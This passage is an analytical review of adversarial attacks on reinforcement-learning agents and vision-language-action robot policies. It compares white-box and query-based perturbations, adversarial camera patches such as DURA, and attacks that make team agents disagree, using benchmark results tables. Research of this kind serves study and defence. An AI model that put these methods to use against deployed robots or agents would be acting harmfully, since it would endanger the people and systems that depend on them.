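On Cheetah Run, SEBA caused a relative loss of 99.8%, compared with 97% for MAD and 82% for PGD. The access gap is −149 points if PGD represents the white-box attacks and −27 if MAD does. MAD is the better choice because it was the strongest white-box attack on every task. The −27 gap is too large to be chance, since returns varied between seeds by only about 11 points under MAD and 4 under SEBA. On Hopper Stand, both attacks left the robot with almost no reward, so the result doesn't show which is stronger.

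Attacks with the same access differed far more in their effect than SEBA and MAD did. On Reacher Hard, SimBA reduced the agent's return to 2.7, while Square did not measurably reduce it. The agent still earned 593 under OPTIMAL, which has the same kinds of access as SEBA, but only 0.3 under SEBA. In this experiment, the quality of the attack therefore mattered much more than access to the weights.

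### The opposite order on Atari

Huang and colleagues also attacked Rainbow agents in three Atari games, where the agent picks from a short list of actions.

| Game | No attack | Critic attack | MAD | PA-AD | OPTIMAL | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34 | 24 | 21 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| Pong | 21 | 14 | 15 | −21 | 18 | 3 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 3,911 | 3,364 | 443 | 7,400 | 982 |

In Pong, PA-AD reduced the agent's score to the lowest possible value, while SEBA caused a normalised loss of 43%. The access gap was 24 points out of a possible 42. It was proportionally smaller in the other games, at 4 points in Freeway (12% of the clean return) and 539 points in Alien (6%).

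Huang and colleagues attribute PA-AD's lead to its full access to the target's gradients. But they also classify PA-AD as a white-box attack in the robot tests, where it did less harm than SEBA on every task, so gradient access alone can't explain both results.

Agents' scores in Pong under the other white-box attacks are suspiciously high. PGD reduced the ordinary DQN of Zhang and colleagues from 21 to −21 with a budget of only 1/255. Here, the critic attack and MAD left the Rainbow agents with 14 and 15 points, using what appears to be eight times that budget. Rainbow agents may be harder to attack than that DQN, but these attacks may also have been well below full strength.

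### Possible reasons for the reversal

An attacker with the weights, the environment and the rewards could also have run SEBA, so the reversal on the robot tasks means that the white-box attacks did less damage than full access allows.

PGD and MAD target the current action, while SEBA is designed to minimise the whole return, which probably gives it an advantage. But SimBA, like PGD and MAD, attacks each frame separately, and it did more harm than PGD on four of the five tasks and more than MAD on three, so something else must have limited the white-box attacks.

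In another test, Huang and colleagues chose one motor and a narrow range of forces, such as −0.6 to −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, and measured how often each attack brought the motor's force into that range. This goal involves only the current action, and a white-box attacker can compute its gradient exactly. PGD still succeeded only 37% to 77% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 91% to 99% for SEBA. Suitable perturbations therefore seem to have existed within the budget, but PGD often failed to find them in its 20 steps.

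Masked gradients could cause such failures. A network's gradient is masked when the effect of small changes to the input is a misleading guide to the effect of larger ones. Square doesn't use gradients, so masking doesn't affect it. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it could outperform white-box gradient attacks on standard classifier benchmarks. On the robot tasks, however, Square did less harm than PGD every time, which counts against this explanation unless Square was badly adapted to motor forces.

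PA-AD and OPTIMAL may have performed poorly because they were designed for short lists of sensor readings. Huang and colleagues argue that both must learn to choose about 20,000 pixel changes at once, which makes training slow and unstable. This explanation is convincing for OPTIMAL, which was weak on all five tasks, but it doesn't fit the original PA-AD, whose director chooses only an action.

The version of PA-AD in this comparison seems to work differently from the original. Huang and colleagues gave it the same generator network as SEBA and report that it does not use the target policy during the attack, whereas the original actor has to compute a gradient on the target at every step. The results on the robot tasks are therefore weak evidence about what the original PA-AD could do with images.

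The actions also differ between the two sets of tests. On Atari, an attacker often only needs to make the agent rate a bad action slightly above the others, whereas a robot can output any combination of forces. PA-AD left 17% to 34% of the clean return on the three tasks with six motors, but only 5% on Reacher Hard, which has two, and 3% on Hopper Stand, which has four. This fits the idea that larger action spaces are harder to attack. But SEBA also did the most relative harm on Reacher Hard and Hopper Stand, so policies for these tasks may be easier to disrupt. Continuous actions alone also didn't stop PA-AD in earlier tests, where the agent observed sensor readings and the attack made the eight-motor robot Ant run backwards.

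Huang and colleagues also ran ablations, removing one part of SEBA at a time. The table shows the return under each version. The last row gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features of clean and perturbed images. A lower FID means the two sets look more alike.

| Task | Full SEBA | No discriminator | Critic trained on clean images | No world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 1.6 | 3.2 | 19.3 | 0.2 |
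| Walker Walk | 35.7 | 22.6 | 118.1 | 36.0 |
| Walker Run | 17.1 | 22.4 | 60.3 | 28.0 |
| Reacher Hard | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Hopper Stand | 1.3 | 3.1 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| FID | 62 | 97 | 61 | 64 |

Training the critic on clean images weakened the attack on every task, as expected if the critic must learn which perturbed images lead to low returns. The discriminator mainly improved the appearance of the images, and the world model reduced the number of environment steps needed without making the attack stronger.

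None of these changes tests why SEBA did more harm than the white-box attacks. Even with a critic trained on clean images, SEBA did more harm than MAD on three of the five tasks. Setting the discount factor to zero would show how much SEBA gains from considering future rewards. Training the same generator with the target's true gradient would show how much access to the weights helps when the rest of the attack is unchanged.

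### The number of queries

On the robot tasks, SEBA used 800,000 queries in training and none during the attack, while SimBA used 400 at every attacked step and Square used 202. The totals are therefore equal when

$$n=\frac{800{,}000}{400}=2{,}000\qquad\text{or}\qquad n=\frac{800{,}000}{202}\approx 3{,}960,$$

where $n$ is the number of attacked steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, SEBA has used fewer queries than SimBA from the third episode on, and fewer than Square by the end of the fourth.

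PA-AD and OPTIMAL, two other learned attackers, each took about 4 million environment steps and 4 million queries to train, 25 times as many steps and 5 times as many queries as SEBA. On Atari, SEBA used 80,000 steps and 400,000 queries, while PA-AD and OPTIMAL each used 2 million steps and 2 million queries. Estimating gradients by finite differences would use up SEBA's allowance of 800,000 queries after about 19 colour images.

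Query totals don't cover everything an attacker needs. SEBA needs 160,000 steps of practice in the environment, with rewards, while SimBA and Square need neither. But if the robot makes 20 decisions per second, a SimBA attacker needs a copy of the policy that can answer 8,000 queries per second. SimBA therefore suits a short attack on a slow system better, and SEBA suits repeated attacks on a fast one.

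### Robots that follow written instructions

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take in a camera image and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Developers usually train these models on demonstrations rather than rewards, so researchers measure the robot's success rate rather than its return. The usual attack also differs in that the attacker places a visible patch in the camera's view and can print almost anything on it.

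In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on the same policies with and without access to the policies' weights. Their method, DURA, makes a patch using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture with some noise added and, after each step, adjusts the picture's internal code so that the patch brings the robot's action closer to a chosen one, such as standing still.

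With the weights, the attacker computes the direction of this adjustment from the policy's gradient. Without them, it tries $K$ random variations of the code, queries the policy on the resulting patches, and estimates the direction as

$$g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k-b)\,\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}\,\epsilon_k .$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is a random variation, $L_k$ measures how far the robot's action is from the one the attacker chose, $b$ is an optional baseline that reduces the variance of the estimate, and $\alpha$ depends on the noise level at that step. The estimate $g$ points more towards variations that give a large $L_k$, so the attacker moves the code in the opposite direction. Each patch takes 100 updates of 2,048 queries, or 204,800 queries in total.

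The table gives the percentage of failed tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. TMA is an older attack that adjusts the patch's pixels directly, and its query-based version used the same number of queries as DURA.

| Policy | No patch | Ordinary picture | TMA, white-box | TMA, queries | DURA, white-box | DURA, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | 23.5 | 39.5 | 99.8 | 42.3 | 100 | 86.0 |
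| π0-FAST | 14.5 | 20.8 | 58.0 | 31.3 | 100 | 100 |

Counting a completed task as a reward of 1 and a failed one as 0 converts these rates to relative losses. For OpenVLA-7B, DURA caused a loss of 100% with access to the weights and 82% with queries. TMA caused a loss of almost 100% with the weights and 25% with queries. An ordinary picture in the same place caused a loss of 21%, so the query version of TMA added almost nothing.

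On π0-FAST, DURA with queries did more harm than TMA with the weights. As with SEBA, the better search made up for the lack of access. The white-box and query versions of DURA both made every task fail on this policy, so the gap of zero between them doesn't show how much access matters. The versions also differed in more than access, since the white-box attacker used the probabilities of the policy's possible actions, while the query attacker measured the distance between movements.

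In a separate test, DURA's failure rate rose from 49% with 128 queries per update to 100% with 2,048. TMA's stayed between 40% and 48% over the same range.

Han and colleagues also made patches using the weights of a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, and appear to have tested them on the same LIBERO policies. The TMA patches caused 86.6% of tasks to fail, nearly as many as patches made in the LIBERO setting and about twice as many as the query version of TMA. An attacker with the weights of a closely related policy may therefore do more harm than one that can query the target 200,000 times.

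Transfer to a less closely related policy is harder. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) introduced UPA-RFAS, a patch designed to transfer, but one made on OpenVLA lowered the success rate of π0 only from 92% to 86% in simulation. In tests by Han and colleagues, UPA-RFAS made π0-FAST fail 26% of tasks, about 5 percentage points more than an ordinary picture did. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLA-Hijack* that patches designed to change the surrogate's actions overfit to how that model represents actions. They instead targeted the features that a policy uses to locate its arm in the image, and made an average of 64% of tasks fail across 12 policies. The patches in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reduced π0's average success rate to 24–26%, although the researchers had optimised them on FastWAM, a different kind of policy.

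An attacker may be able to use a public vision-language model as the surrogate instead of a robot policy. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) made patches using only the public model that OpenVLA was built on. A patch covering 5% of the image lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 69% to between 33% and 41%, compared with 49% for a patch of random noise. The effect nearly disappeared on policies whose robot training had greatly changed the features they inherited from the public model.

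## Nine attacks tested with and without access to the agent

In February 2026, He and colleagues published a test of nine attacks, each run with and without access to the target's weights, against the same agents. Many comparisons use a different method for each level of access, so they can't separate the effect of access from the quality of the attack. One of the nine attacks is the researchers' own, the advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT). The main targets were DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO agents in six Atari games.

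### The two conditions

An attacker with access knows the environment and the target's architecture, weights and training algorithm. It can also attack the target during preparation and record the resulting observations, actions and rewards.

Without access, the attacker can neither inspect the target agent nor query it. It trains surrogate policies in the unattacked environment and computes every attack on them. He et al. trained their surrogates with A2C, ACER and ACKTR, three algorithms related to A3C, and used different network architectures from the targets'. AAT must still observe the target during the attack because its inputs include the target's most recent actions.

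A learned attack's access gap therefore also includes the value of practising on the real target instead of a stand-in.

### How AAT works

AAT uses a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences, to generate each perturbation from recent observations, actions and earlier perturbations. The attacker prepares it as follows:

1. Record 40,000 episodes in which simpler attacks disturb the policy. This is the target if the attacker has access and a surrogate if it doesn't. Four of the attacks listed below (FGSM, Skip, S-T and EDGE) and random noise each supply a fifth of the episodes.
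2. Estimate the "advantage" of each recorded perturbation $\delta$, which is how much more it harms future reward than is usual in that situation: $A=Q(s,a,\delta)-V(s,a)$.
3. Shrink extreme estimates with $\tilde A=A/(1+\lambda|A|)$. With $\lambda=1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and one of 10 becomes 0.91, so a single wild overestimate can't dominate.
4. Train the transformer to produce small perturbations that make the policy take the recorded actions, with the advantage as an extra input.
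5. Train another network to predict the highest advantage available in a state. During the attack, this prediction tells the transformer to produce a perturbation of the most harmful kind.

The published formula trains $Q$ on $r_t$, which He and colleagues also use for the target agent's reward. If $r_t$ had that meaning here, AAT would favour perturbations that help the agent, so it must stand for the attacker's reward.

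The paper argues that earlier attacks fall short because they ignore past perturbations. In principle, the best perturbation depends only on the current state, as the Bellman equation for learned attackers shows, because the targets use only the last four frames. History may still make a good attack easier to learn. On the simulated robot Hopper, AAT reduced the return to 118 with windows of 5, 10 and 20 past steps, but only to 630 with windows of 2, 4 and 8.

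### The other eight attacks

- FGSM perturbs every frame using the network's gradient.
- Skip applies FGSM to only some of the frames.
- S-T is the strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues, from *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which perturbs only frames where the agent strongly prefers one action.
- EDGE uses a method for explaining an agent's behaviour to find the most important steps, and perturbs those with the Carlini–Wagner method.
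- PA-AD learns which action to cause and uses gradients to cause it.
- AdvRL-GAN, which Yu and Sun (2022) introduced in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns from reward to alter a compressed code of the image. A generator network turns the code back into a picture.
- TSGE trains a policy to play badly and perturbs the observations so that the target copies it.
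- PIA learns to minimise the return while keeping the observations statistically close to normal ones.

The reference given for PIA is an old paper on balancing a pole, but the description matches the "perfect illusory attack" of Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*. They illustrate it with a one-step task whose two starting states have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An attacker that always shows the agent the wrong state cuts its expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent could notice that the rarer state now appears twice as often. The illusory attack always disguises the rarer state and disguises the common one half the time, so both appear as often as usual, and the agent keeps a return of 1/6. If PIA is this attack, it does less harm than it could in order to be hard to detect.

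### Results in Breakout

The table gives the results for the DQN agent in Breakout, which scored 355.83 without an attack. The losses are relative to that score.

| Attack | Return with access | Return without access | Loss with access | Loss without access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.30 | 118.32 | 90% | 67% |
| Skip | 31.45 | 88.46 | 91% | 75% |
| S-T | 57.68 | 68.32 | 84% | 81% |
| EDGE | 43.26 | 56.88 | 88% | 84% |
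| PA-AD | 46.35 | 98.48 | 87% | 72% |
| AdvRL-GAN | 32.44 | 40.60 | 91% | 89% |
| TSGE | 6.42 | 43.73 | 98% | 88% |
| PIA | 35.17 | 53.45 | 90% | 85% |
| AAT | 6.56 | 28.32 | 98% | 92% |

Every attack did less harm without access to the agent, by between 8 points (AdvRL-GAN) and 84 points (FGSM). AAT did the most harm without access, although its lead over AdvRL-GAN was only about 3% of the clean return. With access, TSGE did as much harm as AAT.

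With access to the agent's model, S-T was the weakest of the nine attacks and FGSM was in the middle. Without access, FGSM was the weakest, and the agent scored 50 points lower under S-T than under FGSM. The order of these two attacks also reversed against the A3C, TRPO and PPO agents. Someone who chose between them using the target's weights would therefore pick FGSM, even though S-T is stronger when the attacker has to use a surrogate.

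### Rankings in the other games

The next table shows normalised losses for DQN agents in three more games. The floor is −21 in Pong and 0 in the other two. The loss with access is before each slash, and the loss without access is after it.

| Attack | Pong | Chopper Command | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98% / 4% | 89% / 43% | 99% / 88% |
| Skip | 94% / 4% | 78% / 18% | 96% / 87% |
| S-T | 92% / 4% | 67% / 23% | 94% / 86% |
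| EDGE | 96% / 71% | 75% / 43% | 97% / 87% |
| PA-AD | 100% / 74% | 78% / 75% | 99% / 93% |
| AdvRL-GAN | 79% / 82% | 59% / 48% | 95% / 90% |
| TSGE | 86% / 77% | 75% / 56% | 99% / 93% |
| PIA | 91% / 73% | 76% / 53% | 99% / 91% |
| AAT | 100% / 93% | 89% / 84% | 99% / 97% |

The reversal between FGSM and S-T did not recur in Chopper Command, Seaquest or Pong. FGSM stayed ahead in the first two, and in Pong both attacks had almost no effect without access. FGSM's drop in rank did recur, as it was among the three strongest attacks in each of these games with access and sixth or lower without it. In Pong, AdvRL-GAN rose from the weakest attack with access to the second strongest without it, although its own effect hardly changed.

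PA-AD did more harm to the PPO agent in Pong without access to the agent than with it, reducing its reward to −15.67 rather than −10.08. The run with access must therefore have fallen short of the best possible attack.

Qbert and Space Invaders are missing from the table because their published results can't be used to measure access gaps. In both games, almost every average without access matches the average with access to two decimal places, and only the spreads differ. The same is true of the Seaquest results for A3C, TRPO and PPO. The paper also gives different figures for AAT elsewhere. In Qbert, for example, the DQN agent's return without access is 50.56 in one table and 598.55 in another. Even at the higher figure, the agent loses 97% of its reward.

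### Do gradient attacks overfit the surrogate?

He and colleagues write that FGSM, Skip, S-T and EDGE lose the most strength without access to the agent. They say this is because the surrogate's gradients don't match how the target makes decisions, and because the perturbations overfit, exploiting quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. The paper they cite for overfitting is about a different problem, classifiers that overfit during robust training.

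Their Breakout results fit this account for FGSM and Skip but contradict it for S-T and EDGE, whose gaps of 11 and 14 points are smaller than those of every learned attack except AdvRL-GAN. EDGE is the stronger evidence against it, because the Carlini–Wagner method it uses optimises each perturbation over many steps and so has more opportunity than the one-step FGSM to fit features specific to the surrogate. Yet without access, EDGE did far more harm than FGSM in Pong, more in Breakout and about the same in the other two games.

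Yu and Sun provide an independent check on the gradient attacks. They attacked A3C agents first with the target's weights, then with surrogates that had different architectures. The table shows their results in Breakout, where the clean return was 345.83. The L-infinity budget was 0.0003 for every attack except Carlini–Wagner, which has no fixed budget and made changes almost twice as large on average.

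| Attack | Return with access | Return without access |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.30 | 142.40 |
| Skip | 76.11 | 142.20 |
| S-T | 57.73 | 62.10 |
| PGD, ten steps | 58.30 | 80.10 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3.50 | 44.40 |

PGD's gap was only a quarter as large as FGSM's, even though PGD takes more steps. The Chopper Command results were consistent with overfitting, since at a budget of 0.005 PGD did more harm than FGSM with access (the agent scored 540 points against 850) and less without it (2,540 against 2,390). In Pong, neither attack worked without access. Inkawhich and colleagues also attributed the weaker-than-expected results of their multi-step attacks to overfitting. Overfitting may happen in some games, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

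The reversal between FGSM and S-T in Breakout appears here too, and overfitting is a poor explanation for it. S-T used the same budget as FGSM but attacked only selected frames, so FGSM should usually do at least as much harm. Chance could account for much of the difference, because Breakout scores vary greatly between games and Yu and Sun averaged only ten trials without reporting the spread. Their tables also contain at least one error, a Pong average of −22, which is below the lowest possible score.

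*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) suggests another reason for poor transfer. In its image-classifier experiments, adversarial images made on models trained by ordinary supervised learning lowered the accuracy of other models to below 10% in most cases. Images made on models trained by reinforcement learning left accuracy above 40%. The paper's explanation is that strong perturbations are hard to find with gradient attacks on such models. This explanation seems less likely to apply to game-playing agents, since FGSM with access to the weights seriously harmed every Atari target. However, He and colleagues don't report how much the attacks harmed the surrogates.

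An experimenter could help settle the matter by running the same attack for 1, 10 and 100 steps at one budget and recording the returns of both the surrogate and the target. If extra steps harmed the surrogate more and the target less, the attack would be overfitting to the surrogate. If both agents' returns stayed high, the attack would be failing on the surrogate.

### Simulated robots and football

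He and colleagues also attacked agents that control five simulated robots from camera images. They trained both the agents and the surrogates with A3C and D4PG, an algorithm for continuous actions. AAT did the most harm overall, both with and without access to the agent, while FGSM was much weaker without access on Humanoid, Pendulum and Walker.

The paper gives numerical returns only for AAT, in a test of its design. For the D4PG agents, returns under AAT with and without access to the agent differed by 20 to 23 points on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, 42 on Pendulum and 68 on Walker. If these tasks use the control suite's usual scale of 0 to 1,000, the differences are 2% to 7% of the range. The relative losses can't be calculated because the paper shows returns without an attack only in plots.

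The same test compares AAT's three time windows with a standard transformer layer. With access, the windows made the attack stronger in all ten combinations of robot and agent. On HalfCheetah, replacing the standard layer with the windows cut the D4PG agent's return from 51 to 26. Without access, the same change cut it only from 52 to 47, and in two of the ten combinations the standard layer did slightly more harm. Part of the benefit of AAT's design therefore seems to depend on training on the real target.

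In a football simulator, the DQN and PPO agents had returns of 7.12 and 7.88 when not attacked. FGSM worked well with access to the agent but not without it, and AAT did the most harm in both conditions. Under FGSM, Skip and S-T, the player with the ball often lost control of it, while under AAT the player tended to pass to opponents, which led to more goals against the agent's team.

### Defended Pong agents

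The next table shows how DQN agents in Pong scored under five defences. Three change how the agent trains: training under attack, the SA-MDP penalty on unsteady actions, and a method that treats training as a game between agent and attacker. The other two clean up the image before the agent sees it. A median filter smooths out isolated pixels, and MimicDiffusion reconstructs the image.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AdvRL-GAN | AAT |
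|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training under attack | 17.88 | 16.08 | −4.67 | −3.56 | −10.21 |
| SA-MDP penalty | 18.88 | 17.38 | −1.41 | −2.27 | −8.21 |
| Training as a game | 17.96 | 16.63 | −6.21 | −9.56 | −9.74 |
| Median filter | 18.18 | 17.65 | 9.43 | 3.41 | 2.97 |
| MimicDiffusion | 19.48 | 18.74 | 13.57 | 4.54 | 5.43 |

AAT caused normalised losses of 68% to 72% under the three training defences, but 35% to 39% under the two defences that clean the image. It was the strongest attack in 8 of the 12 combinations of the four kinds of agent and three training defences.

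He and colleagues do not state which level of access these attackers had. The defended agents scored 16 to 19 points under FGSM, but an undefended DQN agent had scored 18 under FGSM without access. If the attackers in this test used surrogates, FGSM may have failed for lack of access rather than because of the defences.

The SA-MDP result is consistent with the certificates that Zhang and colleagues computed for their defended Pong agents. The certificates cover L-infinity changes of up to 1/255. AAT's L2 budget of 1.5 is enough to turn two pixels from black to white, which far exceeds that limit.

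### Training data and surrogates

AAT learns from recordings of other attacks' successes, so its strength depends on which recordings it is trained on. He et al. tested three sets of 20,000 episodes. In the "expert" set, FGSM had cut the reward by more than 80%, and in the "medium" set by 50% to 80%. In the "random" set, random perturbations had cut it by at most 50%. The table gives the returns in Seaquest.

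| Target | No attack | Expert data | Medium data | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2,385 | 360 | 367 | 2,326 |
| A3C | 2,857 | 354 | 374 | 2,354 |
| TRPO | 1,857 | 360 | 360 | 2,333 |
| PPO | 2,108 | 360 | 393 | 2,468 |

With random data, the TRPO agent scored 26% higher under attack than without one, and the PPO agent 17% higher. Either AAT learned nothing useful, or the clean and attacked scores come from different agents or settings. The four targets also have almost identical returns in each column of attacked scores, although their clean scores differ by up to 1,000 points.

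Even the expert data left the DQN agent with 360 points, compared with 18 in the main test with access and 80 without. The main test used twice as many episodes and a mixture of attacks, which may explain part of the difference. In Chopper Command, AAT trained on 20,000 episodes from a single attack left the DQN agent with 1,457 to 1,833 points, compared with 409 and 569 in the main test. An attacker therefore needs many varied recordings. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 40,000 episodes take 40 million steps, several times as many as Sun and colleagues used to train PA-AD.

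He and colleagues trained AAT on recordings from A2C alone, from A2C and ACER, and from all three surrogates, and found similar harm in Pong and Qbert. They conclude that the choice of surrogate hardly affects AAT, but every set included A2C and all three algorithms are closely related, so the experiment tests the number of surrogates more than the choice. In the benchmark of Dreamer agents, the choice mattered a great deal.

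Attacks on safety give the claim some support. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* compared attacks built from recordings of the target with attacks built from recordings of another policy for the same task. The median ratio of the safety costs was 1.03 over 11 pairs of policies. However, attacks built from the target's own recordings beat random perturbations in only 19 of 33 cases, so some of these ratios compare two attacks that were no better than noise.

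### Perturbation sizes and repeated runs

AAT's L2 budget was 1.5 for Atari and the robots and 2.0 for football. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1.5 spread evenly over an Atari input changes each value by 0.009, or about two grey levels. The paper gives no budgets for the other eight attacks and reports that their perturbed images differ more visibly from the originals than AAT's do, so the comparison between methods doesn't control for perturbation size. This matters less when comparing one method's results with and without access to the agent, provided its settings were the same in both cases.

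The results in the AAT paper are averages over ten runs, with small reported spreads. Chopper Command awards points in hundreds, so an average over ten games should be a multiple of 10. Most of the averages in Yu and Sun are, but those in the AAT paper, such as 401.32, are not, so each run must have covered several games. The spreads probably describe variation between runs, which is smaller than variation between games.

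He and colleagues ran all the competing attacks themselves, and some look weaker than they should. In Breakout, PA-AD did less harm than FGSM with full access, although it beat the gradient attacks in the Atari tests by Sun and colleagues. The tables have no row for random noise, and they omit two recent attacks because their code was not available.

AAT's speed is also uncertain. One table gives 2.1 milliseconds as the time to generate a perturbation on Hopper, and another gives 125 milliseconds for the same default settings. An agent that acts 15 times a second leaves the attacker only 67 milliseconds per step.

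No independent replication of AAT seems to have appeared yet. The closest comparison is the 2022 study, which covers FGSM, Skip, S-T and AdvRL-GAN. It also found that FGSM loses much of its strength without access and that AdvRL-GAN can do serious harm without the weights, though there AdvRL-GAN trained on the target's own outputs and rewards instead of a surrogate. Both studies report 31.45 for Skip with access in Breakout, even though the target was a DQN agent in one and an A3C agent in the other. This could be a coincidence, or the two studies may not be fully independent.

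## Attacks on teams and attacks by opponents

In the experiments described so far, the attacker edited one agent's observations. If the agent belongs to a team, an attacker can instead look for perturbations that make the teammates disagree, which requires no knowledge of their networks. In a competitive game, the attacker can be the opponent and use its moves to disturb the target, without editing any observations.

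### Making teammates disagree

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies an attacker that can read and perturb a trained team's observations but has no access to the agents' networks, actions, rewards or training environment. The attacker can't train an imitation of the agents because it never sees their actions.

Cooperative agents share a reward, so misleading a few of them can lower the return of the whole team. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, a team fights best when all its units fire at the weakest enemy. Suppose two enemies have health readings of 0.40 and 0.42. If the attacker raises the first reading by 0.03 for half the team, that half fires at the second enemy while the others fire at the first. Both enemies survive longer and keep shooting at the whole team, including the agents whose observations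 the attacker did not change.

The attack, called Misalign, works as follows:

1. Record the team's observations for a few thousand steps.
2. Train an "alignment network" $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from the observations of its teammates, $o_{-i}$.
3. At every later step, use PGD to find the perturbations that make these predictions as wrong as possible.

For $n$ agents, the attacker maximises

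$$J(o+\delta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|f_\theta(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i})-(o_i+\delta_i)\big\|^2,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Suppose two agents both observe an object at position 0.50, and the network has learned that their readings always match. With a budget of 0.05, moving both readings to 0.55 leaves the error $J$ at zero. Moving one to 0.55 and the other to 0.45 raises $J$ to 0.01, so the attack pushes the readings apart. The formula doesn't include the agents' actions or rewards, so part of the attack may be wasted on disagreements that don't affect either.

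A second attack uses no information about the team. It takes its perturbations from a Hadamard matrix, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. If each agent receives a different row multiplied by $\epsilon$, any two agents have half their readings shifted in opposite directions.

### Results on 22 team tasks

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on ten foraging tasks (in which agents collect food on a grid), six simulated warehouse tasks, and six StarCraft battles with teams of 5 to 27. The L-infinity budgets ranged from 0.1 to 0.75 in foraging and from 0.03 to 0.2 in the other tasks. They compared the two attacks with a white-box attack, an imitation attack given 5,000 environment steps, and the most harmful of several kinds of random noise at each budget.

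In six of the ten foraging tasks, Misalign or the Hadamard attack did at least as much harm as the imitation attack. They came close to it in all but one warehouse task. In five of the six StarCraft battles, Misalign beat the imitation attack at many budgets, and in two battles it came close to the white-box attack. The Hadamard attack consistently beat noise in the warehouse but hardly did so in three of the StarCraft battles. Andam and colleagues plotted the returns without listing them, so the access gaps can't be calculated.

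The imitation attack was probably a weak baseline, since Inkawhich and colleagues appear to have trained each of their substitutes on about a thousand times as many steps. The result shows that an attacker with little data may do better by disrupting coordination than by imitating the agents, but it doesn't show that seeing the actions is useless. Misalign was already strong with 1,000 recorded steps, and more data didn't consistently help.

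The study gives figures for how much longer the foraging episodes lasted under Misalign. Agents that take longer to finish use more energy, even if they eventually collect all the food.

| Foraging task | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 grid, agents see everything | +6% | +76% | +286% |
| 8 × 8 grid, agents see two squares away | +5% | +44% | +72% |
| 8 × 8 grid, agents see one square away | +1% | +4% | +12% |
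| 10 × 10 grid, agents see everything | +1% | +29% | +111% |
| 10 × 10 grid, agents see two squares away | +12% | +21% | +54% |
| 10 × 10 grid, agents see one square away | −6% | +8% | +23% |

At the larger budgets, the attack delayed agents less when they saw less of the grid. One would expect this if their observations overlap less and give the alignment network less to learn from. However, a time limit may explain part of the difference. In three of the ten tasks, the increase in episode length was identical at budgets of 0.5 and 0.75, which suggests that the episodes couldn't get any longer. If so, an attack can add less time to a task that already takes a long time without one.

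### Which agents to attack

An attacker who can perturb only some of the agents can also use the alignment network to choose targets, picking the agents whose observations it predicts best. Choosing targets this way in the Hadamard attack lowered the return by a further 11.5% of the clean return on average in foraging, and by about 6% in the warehouse and in StarCraft. The largest extra loss was 58%, in a foraging task where the attacker perturbed two of three agents with a budget of 0.25. In a few cases, it made the attack slightly weaker.

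In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the attacker choose which agent to attack at each step. Their method, AdapAM, trains a policy on the team's rewards to pick one agent and a harmful action for it. The attacker then computes the perturbation on an imitation of that agent. Chen and colleagues call this a strict black-box setting, but the attacker can use the environment and take over an agent's actions while preparing the attack.

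The table shows the team's reward in five of the eight environments under AdapAM, under a white-box attack from 2020 that always perturbs the same agent, and under random perturbations of every agent.

| Environment | No attack | White-box, one fixed agent | AdapAM, one chosen agent | Random, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 9 mixed units | 20 | 13.68 | 9.02 | 9.36 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 20 | 14.56 | 9.57 | 11.08 |
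| StarCraft, 27 marines | 19.24 | 16.78 | 13.87 | 13.19 |
| Football counterattack | 5.21 | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Navigation to landmarks | −547 | −968 | −1,059 | −1,057 |

AdapAM did more harm than the white-box attack in all eight environments. With nine mixed units, the access gap was −4.66 points, or 23% of the clean return. As in the earlier reversals, the white-box attack was not the best one available. Even random perturbations did more harm, though they reached every agent and were larger (0.35 against 0.19 with nine mixed units). In this comparison, which agents the attacker reached seems to have mattered more than whether it could read their networks.

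A fall in the team's return also doesn't show that the other members are fragile. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a single team member acting at random can severely raise the failure rate. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an adversarial partner reduced every target's reward to zero by refusing to collect coins. A method that rules out such sabotage still found a partner that cut one target's reward from 240 to 4.6. This partner exploited a real weakness, because the target relied on the two agents always moving around each other clockwise.

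### Opponents that win by confusing the target

An opponent can't add noise to the target's observations, but it can change them by moving its own body, which the target sees. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to exploit this in games between simulated robots. They use "adversarial policy" to mean an opponent trained to beat one fixed target. The opponent can play against the target any number of times but can't see the target's weights or activations.

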